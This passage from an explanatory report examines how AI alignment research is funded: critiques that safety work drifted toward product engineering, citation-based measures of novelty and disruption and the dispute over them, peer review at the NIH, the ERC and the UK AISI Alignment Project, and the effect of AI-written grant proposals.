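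Ngo objects that clever people can make almost any project pass this test. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so a researcher who wants to do it can pick a scenario in which it helps. Colleagues could have challenged such reasoning, but Ngo says they were too afraid to publicly criticise powerful people.

OpenAI is the main example. Around 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had several theoretical proposals, including debate, for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors. The engineering that followed was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its outputs. Ngo thinks someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done most of it the same way. In a 2022 experiment called InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than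 100 times larger that had learned only from example answers.

Researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly on the argument that looking things up would make it more honest. WebGPT and the work on human feedback led to ChatGPT, whose launch in late 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

RLHF did become a commercial technique. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it and closely related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. But sincere safety research can also produce a useful product. Much of Ngo's evidence about motives comes from personal recollection and from interviews in books about the companies.

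Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Christiano adds that holding progress back would make it faster and more abrupt later. Ngo answers that the InstructGPT results contradict the claim about training on examples. Ngo also says the argument about abrupt progress could excuse speeding up almost anything, as long as one assumes that some other bottleneck remains. Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

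A funder could cause this problem even without counting papers. Asking applicants how a project will make AI safer favours work close to current products, because those applicants can describe a short and plausible path. A theorist trying to define a goal has to give a much longer explanation, with more steps that a reader can object to. However, Ngo's cases come from companies, where money and prestige pushed researchers in the same direction, so they can't show how much harm the question would do on its own. Ngo advises funders to consider how honestly people discuss what went wrong.

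### The case for work that shows results

The same critic on LessWrong wrote that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how far extra work is likely to get. Suppose a hard problem is worth ten times as much as an easy one, but a year's work is a hundred times less likely to solve it. A year's work on the easy problem then has ten times the expected value, and Alice was right to leave.

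Wentworth would answer that progress on an easy problem is worth nothing if an unsolved hard one leads to disaster anyway. The disagreement therefore depends on whether easier research prevents some disasters or teaches people enough to attack the hard problem later. It would do neither if every good outcome requires solving one problem that the easier research doesn't help with. Neither side has shown which of these describes alignment.

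Empirical researchers have a good argument from history. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, doubted that mathematical proofs would align AI systems. Nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind today's models, had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected alignment to go the same way. Some language researchers used to dismiss neural networks for learning surface patterns without real meaning, but the networks kept improving.

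But people learn most from experiments when they can see the failures. Anyone who knows both languages can spot a bad translation. In the diamond vault, the important failure is the one the owner can't see, so the past success of experiments where failures were visible is weaker evidence there.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind gave up an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models. The team now tries to solve specific problems directly and measures progress with empirical feedback. Earlier that year, team members had reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders, a leading tool, on practical tasks, and had made them a lower priority. Wentworth could call this change an example of the streetlight effect. It also looks like a sensible response to disappointing results, which the team discovered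 only because it had a practical test.

Theorists who never test their ideas can mistake an elegant idea for a useful one. MIRI, where agent foundations began, moved from research to communications and policy in 2024 without having solved the field's central problems. But Ngo is enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to understand and align the neural networks that companies are building anyway. Researchers would eventually have to apply that kind of theory to real models.

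Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, points out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. On this view, low average quality is little evidence that alignment is in trouble, and a funder should worry about whether those few can continue. This is less reassuring if Wentworth is right about renewals, since a theorist who will eventually succeed may look exactly like Alice for several years.

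Theorists disagree about the essay. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, was broadly favourable. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise the conference that Wentworth praises, thought it was silly to dismiss most of the field. He defended research on debate and interpretability, though he still considered mathematical work neglected. Another LessWrong reviewer found the account of Carol insightful but objected to judging all research by whether it attacks the central problem. This reviewer argued that people with good taste can do great alignment research by following their curiosity.

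If empirical work already has most of the people and money, another grant may achieve more by funding theoretical research, even if the average empirical project is good. A funder therefore doesn't have to decide whether most empirical research is worthless. Theoretical research is the better choice only if the funder can find theorists who can use the money well, so Wentworth's worry about talent is more relevant here than the argument about selection.

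### How to test the selection claim

If Wentworth is right about renewals, newcomers who start on problems with little visible output should lose funding sooner than equally able newcomers who start on other problems. A list of successful grants isn't enough to test this, because a researcher whose name disappears from Trace may have been turned down, taken a job at an AI company or lost interest. Funders would also have to release their rejected renewal applications, with each applicant's problem and results.

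*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 former fellows that could provide a rougher test. Its compiler lists as an open question how many are still in AI safety one, two or three years later. Someone could label each fellow's first project as conceptual or empirical and compare how many in each group stayed in the field. A difference would be hard to interpret, however, because companies may offer more jobs to people who can run experiments.

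Individual grants can fit the story without proving it. The Long-Term Future Fund paid one researcher $40,000 every six months for two years, and its write-up of a further stipend cited the team's newly published interpretability results. Bob's funders would have reasoned the same way. But by paying for two years, the fund had also shown more patience than Alice received.

An experiment could separate the effect of renewal pressure from that of the avoidance Wentworth describes in Carol. A funder could take newcomers who want to work on hard conceptual problems and give a random half of them three years of funding, and the rest six months with a chance of renewal. If far more of the three-year group were still working on their original problems after two years, short grants would be a large part of the reason researchers leave hard problems. If both groups had moved to easier problems at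 the same rate, longer grants alone would not keep researchers on the hard ones.

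## How studies measure novelty, risk and breakthroughs

A funder who ran that experiment would learn whether longer grants keep people on hard problems, but not whether those people discovered anything important. Researchers who compare ways of funding the life sciences have a similar difficulty. They can't read and judge tens of thousands of papers, so they rely on numbers computed from citations and keywords. Much of the evidence about funding is therefore only as reliable as those numbers.

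### Citations

Researchers usually identify breakthroughs by ranking papers by citations within the same field and year. For example, they might count the citations each neuroscience paper from 2001 had received by a fixed date and call the top 1% or 5% hits. They compare papers within one field and year because researchers cite more in some fields than in others, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

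A citation shows only that another researcher mentioned the paper, perhaps to borrow its method or to disagree with it. It also comes after the work is done. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, distinguish impact, which depends on how other researchers respond, from novelty, which a paper already has when its authors finish it.

### New combinations of journals and words

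Most measures of novelty start from the idea that new knowledge comes from combining existing pieces in ways nobody has tried. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, took the journals in a paper's reference list as the pieces. They listed every pair of journals and kept those that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They then scored the difficulty of each new pair, giving a higher score when researchers rarely cite the two journals alongside the same third journals.

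The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two journals' citation patterns. In a small example, papers from the previous three years cited journal 1 together with journals 3, 4 and 5 on 3, 0 and 5 occasions, and journal 2 with the same three on 6, 2 and 3 occasions. The similarity is

(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) = 33/40.8 = 0.81,

so the new pair adds only 0.19 to the paper's novelty. A paper's total is the sum over its new pairs. One paper from 2001 reported how valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, acts on the control of genes. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine were new, and its total of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field. Researchers later tested the drug against cancer.

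Wang and colleagues tried to exclude accidental pairs by dropping the least-cited half of journals and counting a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. The second rule makes their novelty measure partly a measure of success, since a new pair that nobody reused in that time scores zero.

Other researchers look for new pairs of subject terms. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine label each biomedical paper with about 12 terms from a fixed list, which make about 66 pairs. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, measured novelty as the share of these pairs that had first appeared in the previous three years.

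A related method dates a paper's ideas by the year its words entered the literature. Jay Bhattacharya, now director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Mikko Packalen used it in 2020 to judge the agency's funding. In *Trust in data*, Bishop (2026) examined their files and found that the database treated "customer" as an idea from 1953 and "stakeholder" as one from 1981. One article on the sexual partnerships of African-American crack smokers produced 22 contributions from eight words or phrases, because the method counted a word again for each category it belonged to and each field of the journal. Bishop could not find "crack", "cocaine" or "African-American" among the coded ideas.

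A funder can also compare the text of a proposal with earlier ones. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, used software to learn the usual mix of topics in summaries of recent grants, then scored new grants by how far they departed from it. Unlike a measure based on papers, this score is available before the funder decides, but applicants who knew about it could choose unusual words to raise their scores.

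### How novel papers fare

Wang and colleagues applied their measure to 661,643 articles from 2001 and tracked their citations for 15 years. About 89% of the articles had no new pair. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its field, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. The table compares both groups with papers that had no new pair, after adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

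| Outcome | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from the paper's own field | 11% lower | no clear difference |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
| Years of citations needed before the overall advantage is clear | 9 | 4 |
| Journal's Impact Factor | about 10% lower | about 17% lower |

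Highly novel papers also had more varied results. Their odds of landing in the top 10% rather than the middle were 18% higher, but their odds of landing in the bottom 10% were also 15% higher. An ordinary paper has roughly a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, so odds that are 57% higher mean a chance of about 1.6%. If a funder backed only highly novel work, about 98 papers in 100 would still miss the top 1%.

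When citations were counted for less than three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. A funder who uses citations to decide whether to renew a three-year grant would therefore tend to undervalue the papers that later do best. When only citations from the paper's own field were counted, the disadvantage lasted for the first seven years, and researchers in that field usually review the renewal.

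Much longer delays seem uncommon. An analysis of 450,000 articles from 1980, published in The Scientist, found that papers rarely go almost unnoticed for five years and then become highly cited. Both results can be true, because a paper may take four years to overtake its rivals without ever being ignored.

The evidence on journals is less consistent. A journal's Impact Factor is the average number of citations its recent papers receive, and funders often use it to judge papers that are too new to have been cited. Zhuang and Acuna found that the most novel grants more often led to papers in prestigious journals, which seems to contradict the last row of the table. But novel papers in the 2001 data also appeared in journals with higher Impact Factors on average, before statistical adjustments reversed the sign. Zhuang and Acuna compared grants within the same division of an agency but made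 no such adjustments for journals, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

### The disruption index

Another measure uses later citations to estimate whether a paper replaced earlier work or added to it. For a given paper, nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and nₖ the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The disruption index is

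D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ).

The disruption index, D, runs from −1, when every later paper that cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when later papers cite the paper but none of its references. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both the paper and its references, and 2 cite only the references, D = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4.

The third count, nₖ, can dominate the result. Suppose the author had added a reference to a popular textbook that another 90 papers later cite. Then nₖ = 92 and D falls to 4/100 = 0.04, even though nobody has responded to the paper differently. Researchers also list more references than they used to, which tends to raise nₖ. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) criticises the index on these grounds, and *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that the index's trend over time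 is different without nₖ.

### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that the average disruption index fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010. The University of Minnesota announced the study as evidence that science and technology were becoming less disruptive. Curry and Waltman (2026) note in *Disruption eruption* that the Trump administration cited the study in a policy paper on science.

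Critics objected to the treatment of papers with no references listed in the database. For such a paper, nⱼ and nₖ must be zero, so a single citation gives it D = nᵢ/nᵢ = 1, the highest possible score. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found 972,161 papers with that score in the original data. A fault in the plotting software had left these papers out of the 2023 study's histograms, but they were still in its averages. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references.

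Older records more often lack references, so the average falls as record-keeping improves. When Holst and colleagues removed the maximum scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents. They found that 93% of a random sample of papers with no recorded references did have references in the original document. They also randomly shuffled the citations, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and got nearly the same decline.

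Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) with a model that estimates the effect of missing references separately. Papers without recorded references scored 0.69 higher, and a downward trend remained after this adjustment. The decline was small in absolute terms, at least in the early decades. By 1969 the adjusted average was about 0.013 below its starting level.

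*Nature* published the critique and a reply on August 12, 2026, about three years after the critics submitted their objection. In the critique's new title, artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, a weaker claim than the preprint's. But VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, said that almost the whole decline disappears after correction. It added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said that the decline survives in the critics' own dataset and model, and equals the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. It also said that one in five works in that dataset is not research, including obituaries and children's books that legitimately have no references.

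INSEAD also cites more than 100 independent studies that found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists 105, but Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, and many of the studies use the same index or a close variant, so they could share the same fault. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980. Average disruptiveness could still have fallen if the total number of patents rose faster.

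In October, *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) described the dispute as not yet fully resolved. The 90% figure looks hard to defend because so much of it depends on missing references, but a smaller decline may well be real. The dispute is harder to settle because the original study used a commercial database that its authors were not allowed to share. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) doubt that the index measures disruption, a more basic objection that better data wouldn't answer.

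### Why risk is different from novelty

Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion. The idea was very novel but straightforward to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Judah Folkman's research on how tumours grow blood vessels was so uncertain and technically difficult that few other scientists took it up for over a decade. By then, follow-up work might no longer have counted as novel, but it was still risky.

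Risk and novelty also behave differently in data. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that riskier NIH grants were less likely to be renewed, while more novel grants were more likely to be renewed. They used four measures of risk, all based on the papers from a grant's previous period.

| Measure | How they computed it | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap between the citation percentiles of the grant's best and worst papers | Publishing more papers |
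| Disruption | Highest disruption percentile among the grant's papers | A paper with missing references |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the investigator in the past five years | A collaborator's side project |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs absent from other funded proposals before the same panel that year | Work that belongs with another panel |

The first measure is 86 for a grant whose papers rank at the 98th and 12th percentiles, and 7 for one whose papers rank at the 55th and 48th. Azoulay and Greenblatt also tried the variance and other versions, which makes it less likely that one odd paper explains their results. But with each measure, they infer risk from what happened afterwards. A bold project that happens to produce two average papers looks safe, and a grant that produces no papers is missing from the data.

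### What the measures miss in conceptual alignment

All these measures need many indexed papers, and conceptual alignment researchers write few. Much of their work appears on forums such as LessWrong, where librarians don't assign keywords. Ke and colleagues kept only references between journal articles and lost 10% of the references in their database. The same rule would probably remove most of the sources an agent foundations post builds on. If a database indexed the post but not its links, the post would appear to have no references and would get the maximum disruption score with its first citation.

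The number of people who might cite the work is also small. If theorists publish 60 papers on a topic in a year, the top 1% is less than one paper. Comparing those papers with all of computer science would avoid that problem but would mostly measure the size of the audience. The disruption index is also unstable with so few citations. A paper with three citations and nₖ = 0 has D = 1 if none of the citing papers cites its sources, and D = 0.33 if one does.

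New words are a poor measure of novelty in conceptual alignment research because the field coins so many terms. A routine paper on "eliciting latent knowledge" would look novel because the phrase has been recognisable only since 2021, while a new definition of "goal" could be missed because the word is old. Waiting for citations doesn't help a funder much either. A nine-year citation window for papers from 2021 closes in 2030, and people may have built the systems whose risks those papers discuss before then.

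The measures are least suited to work that shows an approach fails. Suppose a theorist finds a flaw in a popular method for training models to report honestly, and everyone abandons the method. Few people will write further papers on it, so few will cite the result. Those who do will probably cite the abandoned method as well, which pushes the result's disruption index towards −1, the score for work that consolidates earlier research. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that failed projects often stay unpublished. A theorist who spends two years discovering that an idea can't work, and tells only a few colleagues, may save them the same two years, but no database will record the contribution.

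## Project grants chosen by peer review

Specialists in the field help choose which projects receive grants, and they usually help decide whether the funding continues. Theorists whose ideas fail still have to account for the time a grant paid for. Peer review works best when applicants can describe their research in advance and reviewers can check the results afterwards, but conceptual alignment research often meets neither condition.

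### From the call to the renewal

A funder first publishes a call that names the subjects it will fund and the criteria it will use to judge proposals. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the NIH, the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, uses five criteria: the project's importance, novelty and feasibility, the investigator's qualifications, and the institution's ability to support the work. An independent researcher who studies what an agent is would do badly on the last criterion, however good the idea.

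Applicants write a proposal with aims, methods and, usually, preliminary results. A biologist can get those results from a small experiment that shows the method works, but a theorist trying to define what a goal is can show only the start of an argument. By the time the argument is strong enough to convince a sceptic, most of the research may be over. The theorist also cannot honestly promise to find the definition in the second year.

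Specialists read and score each proposal. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite studies in which evaluators gave particular weight to feasibility. Reviewers can reasonably guess whether a team will raise a benchmark score by ten points, but they have little evidence for judging whether a team will find the right concept.

A panel then compares the scores and tries to settle disagreements. Suppose three reviewers give a new theory of agency 10, 9 and 3 out of 10, and all give a routine experiment 8. The experiment wins with an average of 8 against 7.3, although two of the three reviewers preferred the theory. Discussion can make this worse, because reviewers may change their scores more after seeing a colleague's low score than after seeing a high one. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest giving more weight to strong enthusiasm than to the average, in which case the theory would win.

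NIH institutes fund applications in order of peer-review score until the money runs out, although their directors can make exceptions. Winners have promised a particular piece of work, so a theorist who realises after three months that the original question makes no sense has learned something valuable but can no longer follow the plan.

When a grant ends, the researcher reports on the project and can apply for renewal. Reviewers often judge progress by the papers that acknowledge the grant. A bold project that failed and a project based on a poor idea can leave the same record, with no paper, patent or product. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to read the researcher's unpublished arguments.

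### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

Outside researchers can rarely see rejected NIH applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt studied people who already held the agency's standard grant, the R01. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. A cycle runs from one competitive review to the next, and 45.2% of cycles ended in renewal. They ranked the grants on their four measures of risk and adjusted for the holder's age, citations and past funding, the institution, the review panel and several other factors. The table gives renewal rates relative to the middle 80% of grants, in percentage points.

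| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the safest grants' advantage in renewal was larger than the riskiest grants' disadvantage. If the link is causal, a researcher who takes average risks could improve the odds of renewal by taking fewer. The most disruptive grants did slightly better than those just below them. This may be a reward for exceptional work, but ordinary papers with missing references would also score as extremely disruptive.

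Riskier grants were renewed less often, and more novel grants were renewed more often by about the same amount. Adjusting for novelty barely changed the results for risk. The gap between riskier and less risky grants was as large at second and third renewals as at the first, and it stayed roughly stable over the 35 years. It also appeared among researchers whose original proposals had moved away from their earlier work. The NIH had approved those changes of direction in advance, yet researchers who went through with them still got fewer renewals.

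These results are correlations, so they could reflect traits the study didn't measure. A disorganised researcher, for example, might both drift between topics and write weak renewal applications, and no database records disorganisation. Azoulay and Greenblatt calculate that such hidden factors would have to matter at least as much as everything they adjusted for to explain away the results. They also count researchers who never applied for renewal as having failed. Most researchers probably did apply, since the share of grants in the sample renewed in 2015 (35.9%) was close to the success rate of renewal applications that year (34.5%). The study also leaves out rejected first applications, so the true penalty for risk may be larger.

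Some penalty for risky projects may be sensible. Scientists tend to be overconfident about their own projects, and a public agency has to show politicians steady results. A funder may also be right to screen out projects whose failure would teach nobody anything. But Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the NIH goes too far. The penalty was larger for new investigators on most of their four measures, and larger in more novel areas on two of them. In both cases reviewers can't easily predict how valuable a project will be, so they have less reason to reject risky ones.

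They also argue that if panels demand more of risky projects, the risky ones that are renewed should do better than the safe ones. Later patents did cite papers from the risky projects more often, although for extreme outcomes the pattern reversed after an adjustment for earlier output. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison uses all renewed grants, while the argument is about those that only just got through. Patents may also never cite conceptual work such as a theory of what an agent is.

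The typical investigator in this study had already published 56 papers and had finished training almost 19 years earlier. Many alignment theorists are new investigators in a novel area. If the NIH pattern carries over, they are among the groups penalized most for taking risks.

### How reviewers score novel ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how reviewers evaluate proposals before any award is made. They helped to run a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or what other reviewers thought of it.

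Boudreau and colleagues found that highly novel proposals got lower scores, although a little novelty helped. They could not assign novelty at random, so they accept that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. But they attribute the lower scores to reviewers misunderstanding ideas outside the established way of thinking.

Random assignment of reviewers strengthens the study's other result, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The difference between near and distant reviewers reached 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Using only the closest experts would have moved a proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking, on average. Specialists probably notice more flaws. Their rankings also seemed more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, particularly among the best proposals.

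A funder has good reason to send a paper on debate theorems to reviewers who understand them. But the funder shouldn't compare their scores directly with those that generalists gave to an experiment, since the theorem paper could rank lower simply because its reviewers were better informed.

The European Research Council (ERC) set out in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research and told its panels not to avoid risk. Its grants last about five years and average around €2 million. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan examined about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013 in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). They had no access to the proposals, so they checked whether each applicant had published a paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty, or one in the top 1% for citations, in the five years before applying. They measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited pairs of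 journals that earlier papers had not cited together.

Their model calculates a score from an applicant's characteristics, then uses the normal distribution to convert it into a chance of success. A 10% chance, close to the ERC's overall success rate, corresponds to a score of −1.28. Having a highly novel paper but no highly cited one lowers an early-career applicant's score by 0.255 to about −1.54, or a 6% chance. The table applies the same conversion to the other groups, assuming a 10% chance for people with neither kind of paper.

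| Applicant's earlier papers | Early-career | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 6% | 8% |
| Both | 16% | 15% |
| Highly cited only | 21% | 20% |

Applicants with a highly cited paper were roughly twice as likely to succeed, but having a highly novel paper offset part of that gain. The 8% for senior applicants is not statistically distinguishable from 10%, so the evidence of a penalty is stronger for early-career applicants. Raw success rates barely differ between applicants with highly novel papers and other applicants. The penalty appears only after adjustment, partly because applicants with highly novel papers also tend to have more highly cited papers.

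Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the bias, which was about as large in the ERC's second stage, when outside specialists had read the full proposals, as in the first. In the first stage, a panel of 12 to 16 people worked through 100 to 200 short proposals and CVs, and a little over a fifth went forward. Veugelers and colleagues had expected the bias to be worse at this stage, when panel members would be tempted to look up citation counts.

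Veugelers and colleagues also asked whether winning a grant changed what researchers did next. Senior winners were no more likely to publish highly novel papers over the next five years than comparable applicants who had lost. Early-career winners were more likely to do so than applicants rejected at the final stage, partly because the rejected applicants cut back on novel work. The researchers cautiously suggest that those applicants had learned that panels don't reward risk. If so, a funder's rejections can influence research it doesn't fund.

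*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) found that scientists who did novel work applied to a leading programme in Switzerland more often than others but got lower ratings and fewer grants. The NIH results suggest the opposite. One explanation is that panels like moderate novelty but distrust extreme novelty, as they did at the medical school. The ERC study counted only the top 1% of papers, whereas the NIH study covered the whole range and included only people who had already won a grant. The title of the ERC study's journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), replaced "risky" with the more accurate "novel".

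### How well scores predict results

The case for peer review is strong if its scores predict which research will be better. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with the papers they produced. Better scores were associated with more papers and citations, even after they adjusted for the applicants' past work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations.

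Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%. Within that group, scores were poor predictors of which grants would be productive. *Research Funding*, an essay arguing for a lottery, describes the predictions as barely better than chance and cites two smaller NIH studies with similar results.

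Both analyses can be right, because reviewers may be able to separate good proposals from mediocre ones but not the 5th best in a hundred from the 15th. The finer distinction hardly matters when money is plentiful, but in 2015 the NIH funded only 16.1% of applications for new R01 grants, so it was choosing within the range where scores were least informative.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, where the scores of two reviewers of the same application had an average correlation of 0.24. If single reviewers correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers should correlate at about

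k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers would correlate at 0.72/1.48 = 0.49, so a second group would often choose different proposals. Raising that correlation to 0.8 would take 13 reviewers per proposal. A large medical field could supply that many, but 13 people who understand agent foundations would be a large share of the people working on it. The reviewers could also agree with one another and all be wrong about a proposal.

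Li and Agha's defence is weaker for conceptual alignment research because they judged success by papers and citations. A panel that was good at predicting citations could still miss a theorist whose definition turns out to matter ten years later. The NIH evidence does support using reviewers to remove clearly weak proposals, which should be possible in alignment too.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, launched by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2025, is the largest public test of peer-reviewed project grants for alignment. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 research areas and deliberately focuses on those UK AISI thought the AI safety community underrated. At least five are largely theoretical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The others include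 interpretability, benchmark design and cognitive science.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101, about one in eight. Its staff then helped these applicants improve their budgets, plans and "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding, at most 7.5% of all applications.

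The design avoids some of the usual problems. The call includes complexity theory, so theorists know they won't have to disguise their work as an experiment. The advisers include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, who both favour approaches with provable guarantees. Applicants also get help with the full proposal, which should matter most to mathematicians who have never written about AI safety.

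But judging proposals on feasibility and actionability still favours work that can be put to use soon, and asking for a theory of change encourages applicants to offer the convenient justifications that Ngo distrusts. UK AISI could reasonably reply that it is spending public money on a practical problem and has to ask what the theory is for.

The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant but no standard length. The length may matter more to a theorist than the sum, since £450,000 could pay one person for several years or a team for one year.

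UK AISI describes three of the winning projects in detail, and one is clearly conceptual. In it, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome. Their questions include how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time and what it should remember or forget. The physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli combine theory with experiment. They have a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, and will test whether it works at a meaningful scale and gives people more control over what a model learns. The third project, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, mainly involves building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

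The other 57 projects span fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, so the fund has clearly paid for a good deal of theory. But the earliest grantees have had little more than a year, so it is too early to judge the panel's choices by the number of papers published.

UK AISI said applications for another round would open in the summer. It later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded had developed full proposals with its staff and may now have nowhere to resubmit them. A mathematician deciding whether to move into alignment would also want to know who would fund their work after a first grant.

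### Proposals and reviews written with AI

A fund with 800 applications for 60 grants is already hard to run, and AI has made applications easier to write. According to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), the ERC received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 in the previous round. It expects to fund fewer than 5% of them. AI explains only part of the increase. The ERC also widened eligibility from 2–7 years after a doctorate to 0–10 years, and more people applied from outside the EU. In the UK, *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) points to tighter budgets as well as AI.

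AI may also be changing what people propose. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined confidential applications to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) from two US universities with public records of awards. They estimated what share of each summary AI had modified by comparing its vocabulary with that of summaries from 2021 and AI-rewritten versions of those summaries. They then compared proposals in which the same researcher used more or less AI.

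Awards with more AI text resembled the agency's recent awards more closely. Awards with high AI use ranked about five percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those with low use at the NSF, and four points lower at the NIH. The ideas themselves seem to have become more alike, not just the prose, because distinctiveness scores hardly changed when Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite old summaries. But AI may not be the cause, since researchers might use it mainly for routine proposals.

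At the NIH, high AI use in applications was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding and about 5% more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. At the NSF, it was associated with neither a higher chance of funding nor more papers. Since July 2025 the NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work.

Good writing used to be weak evidence that an applicant had thought carefully. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, argue that as writing becomes less useful as evidence, panels may rely more on preliminary data, established partners and track records. Their example is a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a small language, but has no dataset and no agreed measure of success. A rival who studies English has both. If panels keep choosing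 the readier project, the small language will remain neglected because of its past neglect. A theorist who wants to define a goal is in much the same position.

Winning a grant early also makes later funding more likely. Trattner and LaRosa cite a Dutch study that compared young researchers just above and just below a funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding, partly because those below it applied less often. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work resolves. In alignment, such a grant might pay a theorist for six months to find out whether a question is well posed, and it would count as a success even if the answer was a clear "no".

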